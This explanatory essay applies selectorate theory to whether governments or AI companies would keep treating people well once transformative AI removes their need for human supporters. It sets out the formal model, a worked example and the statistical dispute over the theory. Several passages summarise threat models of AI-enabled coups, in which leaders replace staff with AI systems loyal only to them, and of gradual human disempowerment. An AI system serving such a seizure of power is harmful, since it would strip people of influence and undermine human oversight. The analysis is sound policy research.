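# Selectorate theory and whether a controller's past conduct predicts its conduct with AI

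## The argument and the terms it uses

Selectorate theory holds that how well political leaders treat people depends on how many supporters they need to stay in power. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it to explain how governments behave, but it applies to any organisation with a leader, including companies.

A few people have recently applied selectorate theory to arguments about artificial intelligence. Transformative AI would be AI able to do most of the work that economies, armies and administrations now need people for. A controller is whoever decides what the most capable systems do, whether a government, a company or a single person. People who ask which controller would be safest usually compare how the United States, the Chinese Communist Party or the head of an AI company has behaved so far. This comparison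 is useful only if the controller would behave similarly once it had transformative AI. Selectorate theory gives a reason to doubt that it would, because a controller may have behaved well in the past because it needed other people, and AI would remove that need.

### Judging controllers by their record

Examples of the reasoning are easy to find on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long discussed the risks of AI. In spring 2025, a user who was a citizen of neither the US nor China posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asking why so many people assumed that the US government would do better with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would.

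Many answers were about past conduct. One commenter cited China's repression of Hong Kong, Tibet and above all Xinjiang, with its police state for the Uyghur minority, as a bad sign in anyone who might control the future of civilisation. Another credited the United States with mostly leaving other countries alone even when nuclear weapons made it militarily dominant. Erich Grunewald pointed to the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID, and expected the world to hear less about warning signs and reckless decisions if the party oversaw AI development.

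People who leaned towards China also argued from past conduct. One of them noted that American productivity growth over some fifty years had enriched the very wealthy while wages stagnated, and so expected an American AGI to leave most people economically powerless. The commenter who had raised Xinjiang replied that Xi Jinping has spoken against "welfarism" and, in recessions, has preferred subsidising strategic industries to helping consumers. The same commenter also judged companies by their past conduct, and credited Demis Hassabis's team at Google DeepMind with the best track record of using AI for scientific and medical good.

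A June 2026 post, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, states the assumption that one way to tell how a country will distribute future abundance is to look at how it distributes the abundance it has now. The United States does badly on that test, and the author thinks it far more likely that AI will help lock in an oligarchy. The author adds that anyone who expects otherwise must be gullible or believe that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will transform the philosophies of the most powerful Americans. This leaves out the possibility that powerful people could keep their philosophies but come to need everybody else less. On selectorate theory, that reduced need is enough to change what they do.

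Investors and executives make the comparison too. *China Derangement Syndrome*, another forum post, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on "the much darker Chinese vision" that he wants America to prevent. The post argues that China is no threat because it is inward-looking, noting that people born abroad make up 0.1% of its residents, against 15% in America and 14% in France. Critics of the post answered that a country can admit few immigrants and still think the world should belong to it, and that a country which attacks only its neighbours could still conquer much of the world. The two sides therefore disagreed about how to interpret China's record even before considering the effects of AI.

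Some participants in the 2025 debate doubted that a controller's past conduct carries over to its conduct with AI at all. One asked whether Guantanamo Bay implied that an AI aligned with the United States would set up detention camps worldwide. Another argued that neither the American nor the Chinese system has any place for agents with godlike power, so culture and individual psychology might matter more than the system. A third thought that earlier American administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of bureaucratic inertia, but that the current one would not. These are reasonable hunches, but none includes an explanation of why the controllers behaved as they did.

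The June 2026 post also contains one inference of a different kind. Its author suggests that the CCP is so preoccupied with holding on to power that it would see a rogue superintelligence as something like an invasion, and might be more willing to stop it. This prediction is based on what the party's leaders need, and hardly at all on how kind or cruel they have been. Selectorate theory makes this kind of inference systematic.

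### Leaders and the people they need

In selectorate theory, a leader is the person or small group that directs a state, company or other organisation, and is assumed to want above all to keep office. No leader can keep office alone. Even a tyrant needs people to carry the guns and run the ministries, and those people will desert to a rival if they are not rewarded.

The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and so everyone eligible to become an essential supporter. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must have to stay in power. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is the registered voters, and the winning coalition is the voters who carry a candidate to 270 votes in the Electoral College. No president could pay these tens of millions of people one by one, so a president who wants to keep their support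 has to rely largely on public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone, including people who voted for the other candidate. Examples are safety, clean water and the rule of law.

The Soviet Union under Stalin also had a large selectorate. The communists had abolished the aristocracy, and in principle any citizen could rise to high office; Nikita Khrushchev came from a peasant family. But the winning coalition was a tiny circle of senior party and security officials. It was small enough for Stalin to reward with private goods, which are benefits that only members of the winning coalition receive, such as money, posts or licence to be corrupt. Its members also knew that he had many people to choose from if he wanted to replace them. The Soviet state provided public goods too, including free health care and higher education, so it differed from a democracy in the proportion of private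 to public goods. Every government supplies some of both, and according to the theory, the size of the winning coalition affects the proportion.

In a listed company, the shareholders are the selectorate, and the winning coalition is the handful of directors and large shareholders whose votes keep the chief executive in place. A rising share price benefits every shareholder, much as a public good would, while board seats and generous contracts go only to members of the coalition. Workers and customers usually have no vote, but the chief executive still needs them because the company can't run without their labour and money.

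Dependence is a leader's need for other people's support, labour, taxes or obedience, whether or not those people belong to the winning coalition. A dictator depends on conscripts and taxpayers in this sense.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues published an early version of the theory in 1999, in an article on why democracies seldom fight one another. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) sets out the full theory, with the mathematical model and the statistical tests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith rewrote it for general readers as *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), which many people know only through *The Rules for Rulers*, CGP Grey's 2016 animated summary on YouTube.

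### Four steps from dependence to doubt

The argument that leads from dependence to a warning about track records has no canonical statement. Its parts lie scattered across several works, and in order they come to this:

1. A controller's conduct follows its dependence. Leaders provide for the people they need.
2. A record that a controller formed under dependence is weak evidence of what it would do without dependence.
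3. Transformative AI could remove much of that dependence, by doing the work of soldiers, officials, workers and staff.
4. So a controller's track record may stop predicting its conduct once it has such AI.

Selectorate theory is one of several grounds for the claim that a controller's conduct toward people depends on how much it needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose their influence to AI, treats states' service to their citizens as a byproduct of needing their participation and support. On this account, even universal schooling and broad political participation are responses to that need. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can act more independently of them. *The benevolence of the butcher*, whose title alludes to Adam Smith, applies similar reasoning to markets. People pursuing private gain in a market economy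 also produce general prosperity, though there are lapses, as when a factory pollutes a river because it can get away with it. AGI could break the link between private gain and general prosperity because it would replace workers, whereas earlier tools made them more productive.

The broader claim that states need their citizens could hold even if the disputed statistical evidence for selectorate theory turned out to be thin, because a ruler may need the labour and taxes of people who have no say in choosing rulers. But it is vaguer than selectorate theory, since it does not specify how many citizens, or which ones, a leader has to please.

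For the step about evidence, suppose two presidents need the same large winning coalition, but one cares about the public and the other only about re-election. Both build the water system because they need the votes, so an observer who sees clean water cannot tell which president is which. If they no longer needed the votes, the two might behave very differently, and nothing in their shared record would have let the observer predict how each would act.

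Past conduct is weaker evidence the more completely need dictated it. A leader who gave supporters more than their loyalty required, or who treated decently some people of no use to him, has done something that need does not explain. American restraint under nuclear dominance is partly this stronger kind of evidence, because foreigners do not vote in American elections. But the presidents who held back still had American voters to satisfy and allies to keep, so need may explain some of their restraint.

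The most speculative step is the claim that AI could remove a ruler's dependence on human supporters. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff their security apparatus, so there is a minimum number of people a dictator must rely on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how military and government leaders could replace all their human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters to seize power. Surveillance would help them, and *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that AI can radically cut its cost and widen its reach.

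The conclusion is limited because a controller that still needs engineers, voters or allied governments remains partly bound by them, and its record remains partly informative about how it will treat them. The record would lose its predictive value first for the people the controller could most easily do without.

### The theory's appearances in writing about AI

Writers who explicitly connect selectorate theory with AI have so far done so only briefly. The clearest example is *Political Economy Semmelweiss* (bhrdwj, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares neglect of the subject to doctors once delivering babies without washing their hands after handling corpses. Instead of an argument, the post gives readers a prompt to paste into a chatbot, with instructions to apply selectorate theory, geopolitical realism and forecasts about AI and robotics to humanity's situation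 in 10 to 20 years, "without inserting unjustified humanitarian assumptions". Readers voted the post down. One objected that it makes no case of its own beyond the chatbot's output, and bhrdwj replied that the conclusions are obvious to anyone who has read the theory.

Selectorate theory makes predictions about leaders who need few supporters. Applying those predictions to AI also requires showing that AI would put leaders in that position and what such leaders would do with everyone else, and neither is obvious.

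Another short post on the same forum covers the theory in one sentence, predicting that political systems will favour smaller groups and disenfranchise the rest as AI shrinks the coalition that leaders need. A LessWrong commenter drew on *The Dictator's Handbook* to put the theory in simpler terms, saying that a country that needs skilled labour for its tax revenue gets schools and roads, whereas a country with gold near its ports does not need them. A reply pointed out that some people end up with power in the book's cases, so the theory alone does not predict a catastrophe for all of humanity.

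### An uninformative record is not a bad omen

The four steps support the conclusion that the record tells us little, but not that the controller will behave badly. If need explains why a president built the water system, then the system is not evidence that the president cares about the public or that the president is indifferent to it. Predicting bad conduct requires a further premise about what leaders want once their office is safe, and selectorate theory provides little basis for one. Under one of the rules for rulers in *The Dictator's Handbook*, the ruler decides how to use whatever remains after the supporters have had their share, and could spend it on palaces or on hospitals.

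The same discount applies to bad records, because repression by an insecure government is an uncertain guide to how a secure one would behave. Rulers censor and imprison critics partly because they fear losing power, and a party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to do either. It might relax, but it might also carry on from habit or conviction, and firmly entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed.

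The past conduct of the United States and China is therefore weaker evidence of how each would act with AI. Part of the American advantage that the forum commenters saw may come from the number of people an American president has to please. Discounting that part narrows the gap between the two countries but does not put China ahead.

*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that, regardless of who develops artificial superintelligence, the result by default would be a global dictatorship in all but name, because whoever controls it could defeat any opposition. This claim is about how much power the controller would have. How it would treat everyone else is a separate question, and its conduct while opponents could still defeat it is poor evidence for an answer.

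## How the number of essential supporters shapes what a leader provides

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) uses a formal model to work out how much leaders provide for the people they need, and in what form. In the model, a leader receives a fixed revenue and has to keep supporters, whether few or many, from deserting to a rival. The results show how much of the revenue the leader must spend, how the spending divides between public and private goods, and how much the leader can keep.

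### How a leader keeps office

The model is a game that repeats every year. Each year starts with revenue R. The leader picks a winning coalition of W people from the S people in the selectorate, and announces how much to spend on public goods and how much to give each coalition member in private goods. A challenger then makes a counter-offer to a coalition of the same size, which must include at least one of the leader's supporters. Everyone in the selectorate chooses a side, the winner spends as announced, and a new challenger appears the next year.

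A challenger who loses gets nothing, and so is willing to promise all of R to the people who would bring about the change of power. The leader cannot beat that offer for the current year without spending everything too. But supporters also care about later years, when the challenger might drop them from the coalition. Leaders like some people more than others, for reasons ranging from friendship to shared ideology, and Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues call this liking affinity. Everybody knows whom the present leader favours, but the challenger's favourites become known only when the challenger takes office and rebuilds the coalition around them. In a talk that appears in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita described the challenger's offer as an invitation to rob the palace today, with no credible promise of a place in the coalition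 tomorrow.

A supporter who defects therefore has a W/S chance of belonging to the new leader's lasting coalition. This ratio is called the loyalty norm. If a junta depends on ten officers drawn from a thousand who are eligible, a defector has a 1% chance of keeping a place. If only twenty are eligible, the chance is 50%. When the ratio is lower, a supporter risks more by defecting, so the leader can provide less and still keep that supporter loyal.

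The leader's best plan is to spend just enough to match the full value of the challenger's offer, counting future years. Whatever remains is the discretionary surplus. In the model the leader always survives, because matching the offer leaves no supporter a reason to leave. The size of the coalition affects only how much the leader must spend to survive.

Real leaders do sometimes lose power, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that leaders can hold a large surplus in reserve to compensate supporters when something goes wrong. Leaders who need few supporters should therefore be safer in a crisis as well as richer in ordinary years.

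### Why a larger coalition gets more public goods

In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. Whether this is the best reward depends on W, the number of essential supporters. If there are ten, the leader can instead pay them $100 each, which they prefer. A hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. The preference switches at fifty. The leader cares equally little about the rest of the population in both cases, but they also benefit from the public good when there are a hundred supporters.

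A simpler version of the model, in lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), turns this into a rule. Suppose a public good costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen. If the leader has already decided how much to spend on a coalition of W members, buying the good reduces each member's cash by p/W and gives each member a benefit worth 1. The leader therefore provides it only if p is less than W, although the country as a whole gains whenever p is less than the total population. A leader with a small coalition will thus turn down many projects whose benefits far exceed their costs.

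The same slides show that a challenger uses a different threshold and offers the public good whenever p is less than S. People who doubt they will have a place in the next coalition put little value on its private goods, but a public good reaches them either way. A rival can therefore promise clean water that the present leader refuses to supply, and the leader can still win by paying a few people in cash. The rival may be sincere about the water and still drop the plan after becoming a leader with a small coalition.

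Most real policies mix the two kinds of reward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take an example from Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. Government boards bought crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and kept production going with cheap loans and subsidised fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, while the subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help. Corruption can also reward chosen supporters. Where taxes are hard to collect, letting supporters take money themselves is cheaper than raising the money and paying them.

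### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. Revenue is 100, and the selectorate consists of ten equal blocs, such as the army, the civil service and the main regions. The leader needs the support of W of these blocs. The leader spends g on public goods and gives each essential bloc a private good worth z, so total spending is g + Wz.

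An essential bloc's payoff in one year is z + 2√g, and every other bloc's payoff is 2√g. Because of the square root, each further unit of public spending adds less than the one before. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) puts square roots on both private and public goods. Like the model here, lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2019) combine a private good that counts in full with a public good that has diminishing returns.

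The leader first needs to find the cheapest mix of private goods and public spending. Giving every essential bloc one more unit of private goods costs W and raises each bloc's payoff by 1. One more unit of public spending costs 1 and raises each bloc's payoff by 1/√g. The two give equal value for money when √g = W, so the cheapest mix has g = W². A challenger with the same coalition size faces the same costs and also spends W² on public goods, which leaves R − W² to divide among W blocs, or R/W − W each.

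The leader must now set z high enough to keep them. Let the discount factor d be 0.8, which means that a payment next year is worth 80% of the same payment now. All the future years together are then worth d/(1−d), or four times a single year. Public spending is the same whoever wins, so it drops out of the comparison. A bloc that stays receives z this year and every year after. A bloc that defects receives R/W − W this year and, in later years, has a W/S chance of receiving z. Setting the two equal gives

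z = (R/W − W) / [1 + (d/(1−d))(1 − W/S)].

With five essential blocs, the challenger can offer each bloc 15 in the first year, but the leader can keep their support by giving each only 5. A loyal bloc gets 5 now and a future worth 20, for a total of 25. Defecting is also worth 25, because the bloc would get 15 now and an even chance of that same future.

| Essential blocs (W) | Public spending | Private good per essential bloc | Total spending | Surplus | Payoff to an essential bloc | Payoff to any other bloc |
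|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 23.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.0 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.5 | 84.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 16 |

A leader who needs eight blocs has to spend 84 of the 100, most of it on public goods. One who needs a single bloc spends 22.5, almost all of it on that bloc. The gap between insiders and outsiders is also wider when W is small. A single essential bloc does nearly twelve times as well as the others, whereas eight essential blocs do only slightly better than the two that the leader can ignore.

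The row for eight blocs depends on the rule for removing a leader. In this example, as in the 2008 model, a leader loses office if any one essential bloc defects. The 2002 model also requires the challenger to assemble W supporters. Under that rule, once W is more than about half of S, a leader can survive by keeping just enough supporters to leave the challenger short of W. With eight of ten blocs required, three loyal blocs would be enough. Raising W further then shrinks the group that the leader has to please, so the results reverse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare. They point out that a prime minister needs at most half the legislators, and each of those legislators needs at most half the votes in a district, so the prime minister needs at most a quarter of the electorate. The rule still matters for anyone who wants to protect the public by requiring near-unanimous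 support for a leader, since that might make the leader harder to remove.

### The size of the selectorate and the value of the future

The example also separates the effect of the loyalty norm from that of coalition size. If the five essential blocs come from a pool of a hundred equally suitable blocs instead of ten, the leader still spends 25 on public goods, but the private payment falls from 5 to about 3.1 per bloc, because a defector has only a 5% chance of keeping a place. The surplus rises from 50 to about 59. If the pool held only the five blocs themselves, defection would carry no risk, and the leader would have to spend the entire 100. In the general model, a larger selectorate also reduces public goods. They stay fixed here only because private goods in the example have no diminishing returns.

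This gives leaders a reason to like universal suffrage, as long as the votes count for little. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) observe that in autocracies with rigged elections and universal adult suffrage, any citizen has some chance of gaining political influence. Any of them could therefore replace a demanding supporter, as Soviet citizens could replace Stalin's officials. In the 2002 model, leaders most prefer a tiny coalition drawn from a huge selectorate.

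In the model, leaders give less to supporters who are more patient. The incumbent's advantage lies entirely in future payments, so the more supporters value those payments, the less the leader has to give them now. In the example, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the private payment to each of five essential blocs from 5 to about 2.7 and increases the surplus to about 61.

These savings exist only because supporters believe the leader will keep paying them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, doubts that an absolute ruler can count on this belief. A ruler who has won is tempted to deny debts to past supporters, and supporters who foresee this will not fully commit themselves. Myerson argues that a leader can do better by organising supporters into a court that can bring the leader down.

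His point greatly changes the worked example. If an essential bloc thought its future place was no safer under the present leader than under a challenger, the leader would have to match the challenger's whole offer immediately, and the surplus would be zero at every coalition size. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues avoid this result by assuming that leaders have already chosen the people they like best and have no reason to drop them. That is plausible for a settled ruler but much less so for one who has just seized power. Rulers with few supporters may therefore have less freedom than the table implies, although a court of the kind Myerson describes protects the ruler's backers and doesn't have to do anything for the public.

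### What the leader must do and may do

In selectorate theory, a leader who needs a smaller coalition has to provide less and has a larger surplus to use as they choose. In the example, moving from eight essential blocs to one cuts required public spending from 64 to 1 and raises the surplus from 16 to 77.5.

Suppose a leader is as public-spirited as possible and puts the whole surplus into public goods, without cutting anyone's private payment. Public spending would reach 80 with eight essential blocs and 78.5 with one. The most the public could hope for is therefore almost the same in the two systems, but the least it could get is very different. A leader who needs eight blocs will spend between 64 and 80 on public goods, so an observer could predict the amount fairly well without knowing anything about the leader's character. A leader who needs one bloc could spend anywhere from 1 to 78.5,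 and the amount depends almost entirely on the leader's character.

A president who cares about the public and one who cares only about re-election would therefore differ by at most 16 units while they needed eight blocs. If they then needed only one bloc, they could differ by more than 77 units.

### Who gains from a larger coalition

People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they always gain when W rises. In the general model they also gain when S falls. Leaders prefer a smaller W and a larger S. Adding people to the coalition has two opposing effects on its members. It divides the private goods among more recipients, which makes each member worse off. But it also makes a defector more likely to find a place under a new leader, which forces the present leader to spend more on everyone.

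At first the dilution outweighs the extra spending, so an essential bloc's payoff in the table falls from 23.5 to 14 as the coalition grows from one bloc to three. After that the extra spending matters more, and the payoff climbs to 18.5 at eight blocs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same lopsided dip in their general model, and in the Harvard talk Bueno de Mesquita likened it to the Nike logo. They use it to explain how a king and his court can come to disagree about the court's size. While the court is very small, both want to keep it that way. If it grows past the bottom of the dip, the king still wants a smaller court, but the courtiers gain from admitting more people, since they have already lost most of their private rewards and a larger court would make the king work harder for them.

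Even past the bottom, however, some members might do better still by returning to a tiny coalition, if they were sure of staying in it. The cut point is the coalition size above which members can gain only by enlarging the coalition further. At that size, their payoff has climbed back to the level of the peak at the tiny end. The claim that countries above the cut point are safe from coups rests on this change in what members want.

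With a discount factor of 0.8, the worked example has no cut point. Even if all ten blocs were essential, each would receive 20, which is less than the 23.5 that a single favoured bloc receives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the favoured bloc's payoff drops to about 12.9, and members of a larger coalition pass that level just after W = 5. The cut point therefore depends on how much supporters value the future as well as on how many people a leader needs. The comparison also assumes that members know they would keep their places if the coalition shrank. If a coalition of five shrank to one, four blocs would lose their places, and without knowing which four, most members would have good reason to keep the coalition at five.

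### Taxpayers and rebels

The basic model assumes that revenue doesn't depend on what the leader does and that people outside the coalition can do nothing about the result. Neither assumption holds for most governments, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith relax both. In their 2008 model, public goods make citizens more productive and the government taxes what they produce, so roads and schools pay back part of their cost. The government may also have free resources, meaning revenue such as oil income or foreign aid that doesn't depend on citizens' work.

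Tax revenue also gives a leader a reason, independent of the winning coalition, to provide public goods. Suppose, in the worked example, that each unit of public spending brought back half a unit in taxes. Public goods would then cost the leader half as much, and a leader with one essential bloc would spend 4 on them instead of 1. If the government later found a way to raise the same revenue without its citizens, spending would fall back to 1, even though the same bloc remained essential.

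Leaders who depend on taxpayers don't always treat them gently. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argue that a leader with a small coalition prefers taxes high enough to maximise revenue, because the leader can exempt or compensate the few essential supporters. The 2002 article compares such leaders to a reverse Robin Hood. With a large coalition, the supporters are themselves most of the taxpayers, and heavy taxes would cost them more than the spending was worth.

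The possibility of revolt also gives outsiders some influence, but it can lead a leader to provide either more public goods or fewer. A leader might provide more to make rebellion less attractive. But freedom of speech and assembly are public goods that help people organise a rebellion, so a leader who fears one may take them away. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. Stopping people from meeting and exchanging information reduces the revenue of a government that relies on taxes, but not that of a government with enough oil.

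### Rewards fall with time in office

So far, this section has explained what a leader provides mainly by the number of essential supporters, and has assumed that a leader with a given coalition behaves the same way every year. The theory's founders have since dropped that assumption. In *Political Life Cycles*, which appeared in January 2026, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita argue that leaders provide less the longer they stay in power.

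In the original model, new leaders discover at once whom they like and trust. In the newer one, they find out slowly, because supporters try to seem likeable and leaders reassure supporters until they dismiss them. Each year the leader identifies and replaces some unwanted supporters. Suppose that half of a new leader's supporters are unwanted and that the leader identifies a fifth of those who remain each year. An average supporter then has a 10% chance of dismissal in the first year, which falls to about 2% a year after ten years.

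Early in a leader's tenure, supporters have little confidence in their future rewards, so the leader has to reward them generously. Fidel Castro replaced two of his 21 original ministers before the end of 1959 and four more in 1960. Supporters who survive such purges expect to receive benefits for a long time, so the leader can keep their loyalty with smaller rewards. They also become more willing to put down revolts, which reduces the leader's need to placate the public. Total rewards fall, and private goods make up a growing share of them.

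Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, comparing each country with itself over time and allowing for the size of the winning coalition. Time in office mattered much less than coalition size. Between a leader's first and tenth years, the total of public goods, private goods and freedom of assembly fell by about 0.13 standard deviations. Doubling the coalition from 0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a rise of about one standard deviation. Freedom of assembly alone fell by about 0.2 standard deviations over the same period in office, and the larger coalition was associated with a rise of 1.2.

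The result is also fragile. When Melnick and his colleagues compared each leader only with himself or herself, the findings on freedom of assembly and torture held up, but the other policy results lost statistical significance. The results for actual spending on health, education and defence were in the expected direction but were not significant either. The average leader lasts only about four years, which leaves little data for this comparison. If the pattern is real, a leader's good conduct in the first few years would slightly overstate how well the same leader will behave later, even if the country's institutions did not change.

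### The model has no leader without supporters

All these versions assume that nobody rules alone. Melnick and colleagues still write that every leader, democrat or autocrat, must spend some revenue on private goods for essential supporters. The assumption is reasonable for every government so far, but it limits what the model can show about a leader who no longer needs supporters because of AI.

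The table can be extended below W = 1 if the essential supporters can be smaller than a bloc. As W falls from one towards zero, required public spending disappears, but total spending settles at about 20, leaving a surplus of 80. Even if the leader needs only one bodyguard with the power to change the government, a challenger can offer that bodyguard the whole revenue, so the leader has to spend about a fifth of it to keep the bodyguard loyal.

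With exactly zero essential supporters, the challenger has nobody to win over, and the formula for the private payment requires dividing by zero. The leader no longer has a reason to spend the last 20, but the model derives the leader's behaviour from a contest that no longer exists. In the closest case that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider, supporters like the leader so much that they stay loyal without any reward. The leader can then provide no public or private goods and remain in office. They set this case aside because they wanted to study how institutions affect policy. A leader would be in much the same position if soldiers and officials obeyed regardless of how the leader treated them, as AI systems built for loyalty to one person might.

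For a leader who needed nobody's support, the whole revenue would be surplus. In the model, leaders value whatever they do not have to spend on staying in power, but the model does not specify what they do with it, so it does not directly predict how such a leader would treat everyone else.

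## How well the data support the theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* tests selectorate theory on a large sample of countries, comparing governments that need many supporters with governments that need few. The results matter for the argument about AI because it starts from the claim that a controller's conduct depends on how much it needs people, which is a claim about how rulers have behaved. If governments that need many supporters treat people well for some other reason, a government that stopped needing its people might go on treating them well.

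### How the book measures coalition size

Nobody has a list of every leader's essential supporters, so Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues estimated W from general features of each political system. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, describe this estimate as an index from 0 to 1 based on four features: whether the regime is civilian, whether the chief executive wins office in a competitive election, whether anyone who is politically active may seek that office, and whether stable political groups compete for power. For S, a country scores 0 if it has no legislature, 0.5 if it has an unelected one and 1 if it has an elected one.

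W therefore takes only five values and S only three. Neither is a count of people, so a W score of 1 does not mean twice as many essential supporters as a score of 0.5. The founders called their measures "crude and primitive" but good enough to detect broad tendencies. The scores barely distinguish one autocracy from another at the low end, and China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores for nearly the whole period. Researchers therefore cannot use these scores to learn what happens when a ruler who already needs few people comes to need even fewer, which is the change that AI might bring to an autocracy.

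Most of the components of W come from the Polity project, which also produces a widely used democracy score. As a result, W is correlated with democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) reports a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. W and the loyalty norm, W/S, have a correlation of 0.99 and are in practice the same variable, so the book's data cannot separate the effect of needing many supporters from the effect of drawing them from a small pool. Separating W from democracy is possible but hard, and the main statistical dispute about the theory is over how its founders tried to do it.

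### Coalition size or democracy

Suppose countries with large coalitions spend more on health, and most of them are also democracies. An ordinary regression that includes both measures estimates the effect of each from countries where the two don't match, such as one with a larger coalition than is usual for its democracy score. The variation in spending that the two explain jointly is not attributed to either.

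Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues used a different method, residualization. They first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the residual, the part of the score that the prediction missed. The residual is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the regression attributes to W everything that W shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that this method gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether. When they regressed government spending on W alone using the book's data, the coefficient was 7.76, and it was still 7.76 when they added the democracy residuals.

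Government spending is one of the theory's central tests, because leaders with larger coalitions should have to spend more to keep them. The book's full analysis controlled for democracy and income using residuals instead of the actual figures. It gave W, the measure of coalition size, a coefficient of 2.32, which means that governments with the largest coalitions spend about 2.3% of GDP more than those with the smallest. When Clarke and Stone used the actual figures, the coefficient became −4.47. This result was statistically significant and linked larger coalitions to lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

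For national savings, the book's coefficient on W was 12.64. To find how much of this came from the method, Clarke and Stone multiplied W's overlap with each control by that control's own effect on savings. The result is about −7.8 for democracy (1.01 × −7.74) and about 23 for income (3.69 × 6.24), which gives a total bias of about 15.2. Subtracting this bias leaves a coefficient of about −2.6. The book's coefficient had mostly reflected the effect of income, because rich countries save more and tend to have large coalitions. The overlap with democracy had lowered the coefficient.

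Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from the book's chapters on economic performance and on public and private goods. Of these, 37 stayed significant with the same sign, though most of them shrank. Another 28 were no longer significant, and five were significant with the opposite sign. The results that failed included those the theory's founders considered most important, on government spending, economic growth and political freedom. The book's method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70 cases. For example, the book attributed nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy to the largest coalitions. Clarke and Stone found this more than four times too large, which leaves at most a little over three years.

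The founders have a partial defence. If large coalitions make countries richer and more democratic, then controlling for wealth and democracy removes part of their effect. The founders made a version of this argument privately to Clarke and Stone, saying that democracy is itself a function of coalition size (W). Clarke and Stone replied that ordinary regression can still estimate the effect W has other than through democracy, provided that the unmeasured influences on democracy are unrelated to those on the outcome. This estimate may well understate the total effect of W, but the book had claimed precisely that W has an effect of its own after controlling for democracy.

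Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, taken from G. Bingham Powell's work on elections. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were statistically insignificant and only two, on income and openness to trade, supported it. But Powell's work compares established democracies, so this test has little bearing on autocrats.

### The founders' reply

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, published in the same issue of the journal, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of residualization but denied that the theory had failed. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that W, their measure of coalition size, does not include. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the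 other elements of democracy did.

The two sides got different results at least partly because they separated W from democracy differently. Clarke and Stone controlled for a whole democracy score, which shares ingredients with W, while Morrow and colleagues controlled only for the part not shared with W. Competitive election of the chief executive is one of the four ingredients of W, and most people would also call it the core of democracy. If it leads to better schools, the two sides can disagree about whether to credit the size of the coalition or democracy.

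Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical after the reply because the new tests still relied on a poor measure of W, the size of the winning coalition. Hanson had earlier found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affected public goods beyond what measures of political rights and competition already captured.

The AI argument depends more on why democracy works than on whether W or democracy better explains good government. Elections may produce good government because leaders need votes, which is itself a form of dependence. If so, the first step of the argument still holds even if Clarke and Stone are right, but nobody could use W to estimate how much a government's conduct would worsen as it came to need fewer people.

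The first step is weaker if democracies treat people well because of norms, law or culture. A judge who rules against the government because she believes in the law would still believe in it after the government stopped needing taxpayers, so more of a democracy's good record would carry over to a period in which it had transformative AI. The 2008 regressions cannot show which explanation is right, because countries with high democracy scores usually have both leaders who need votes and judges who believe in the law.

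The theory's founders have since built a better index of coalition size, using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which thousands of experts rate countries' political institutions. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the index with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy, using statistical tests of how well rival models fit the same data. The new index generally did best, both across all countries and among democracies and non-democracies separately. The results within each group support the theory most, because a simple division into democracies and dictatorships could not produce them. But the index could fit well even if coalition size does not cause the policies, and the theory's founders both designed the index and ran the comparison.

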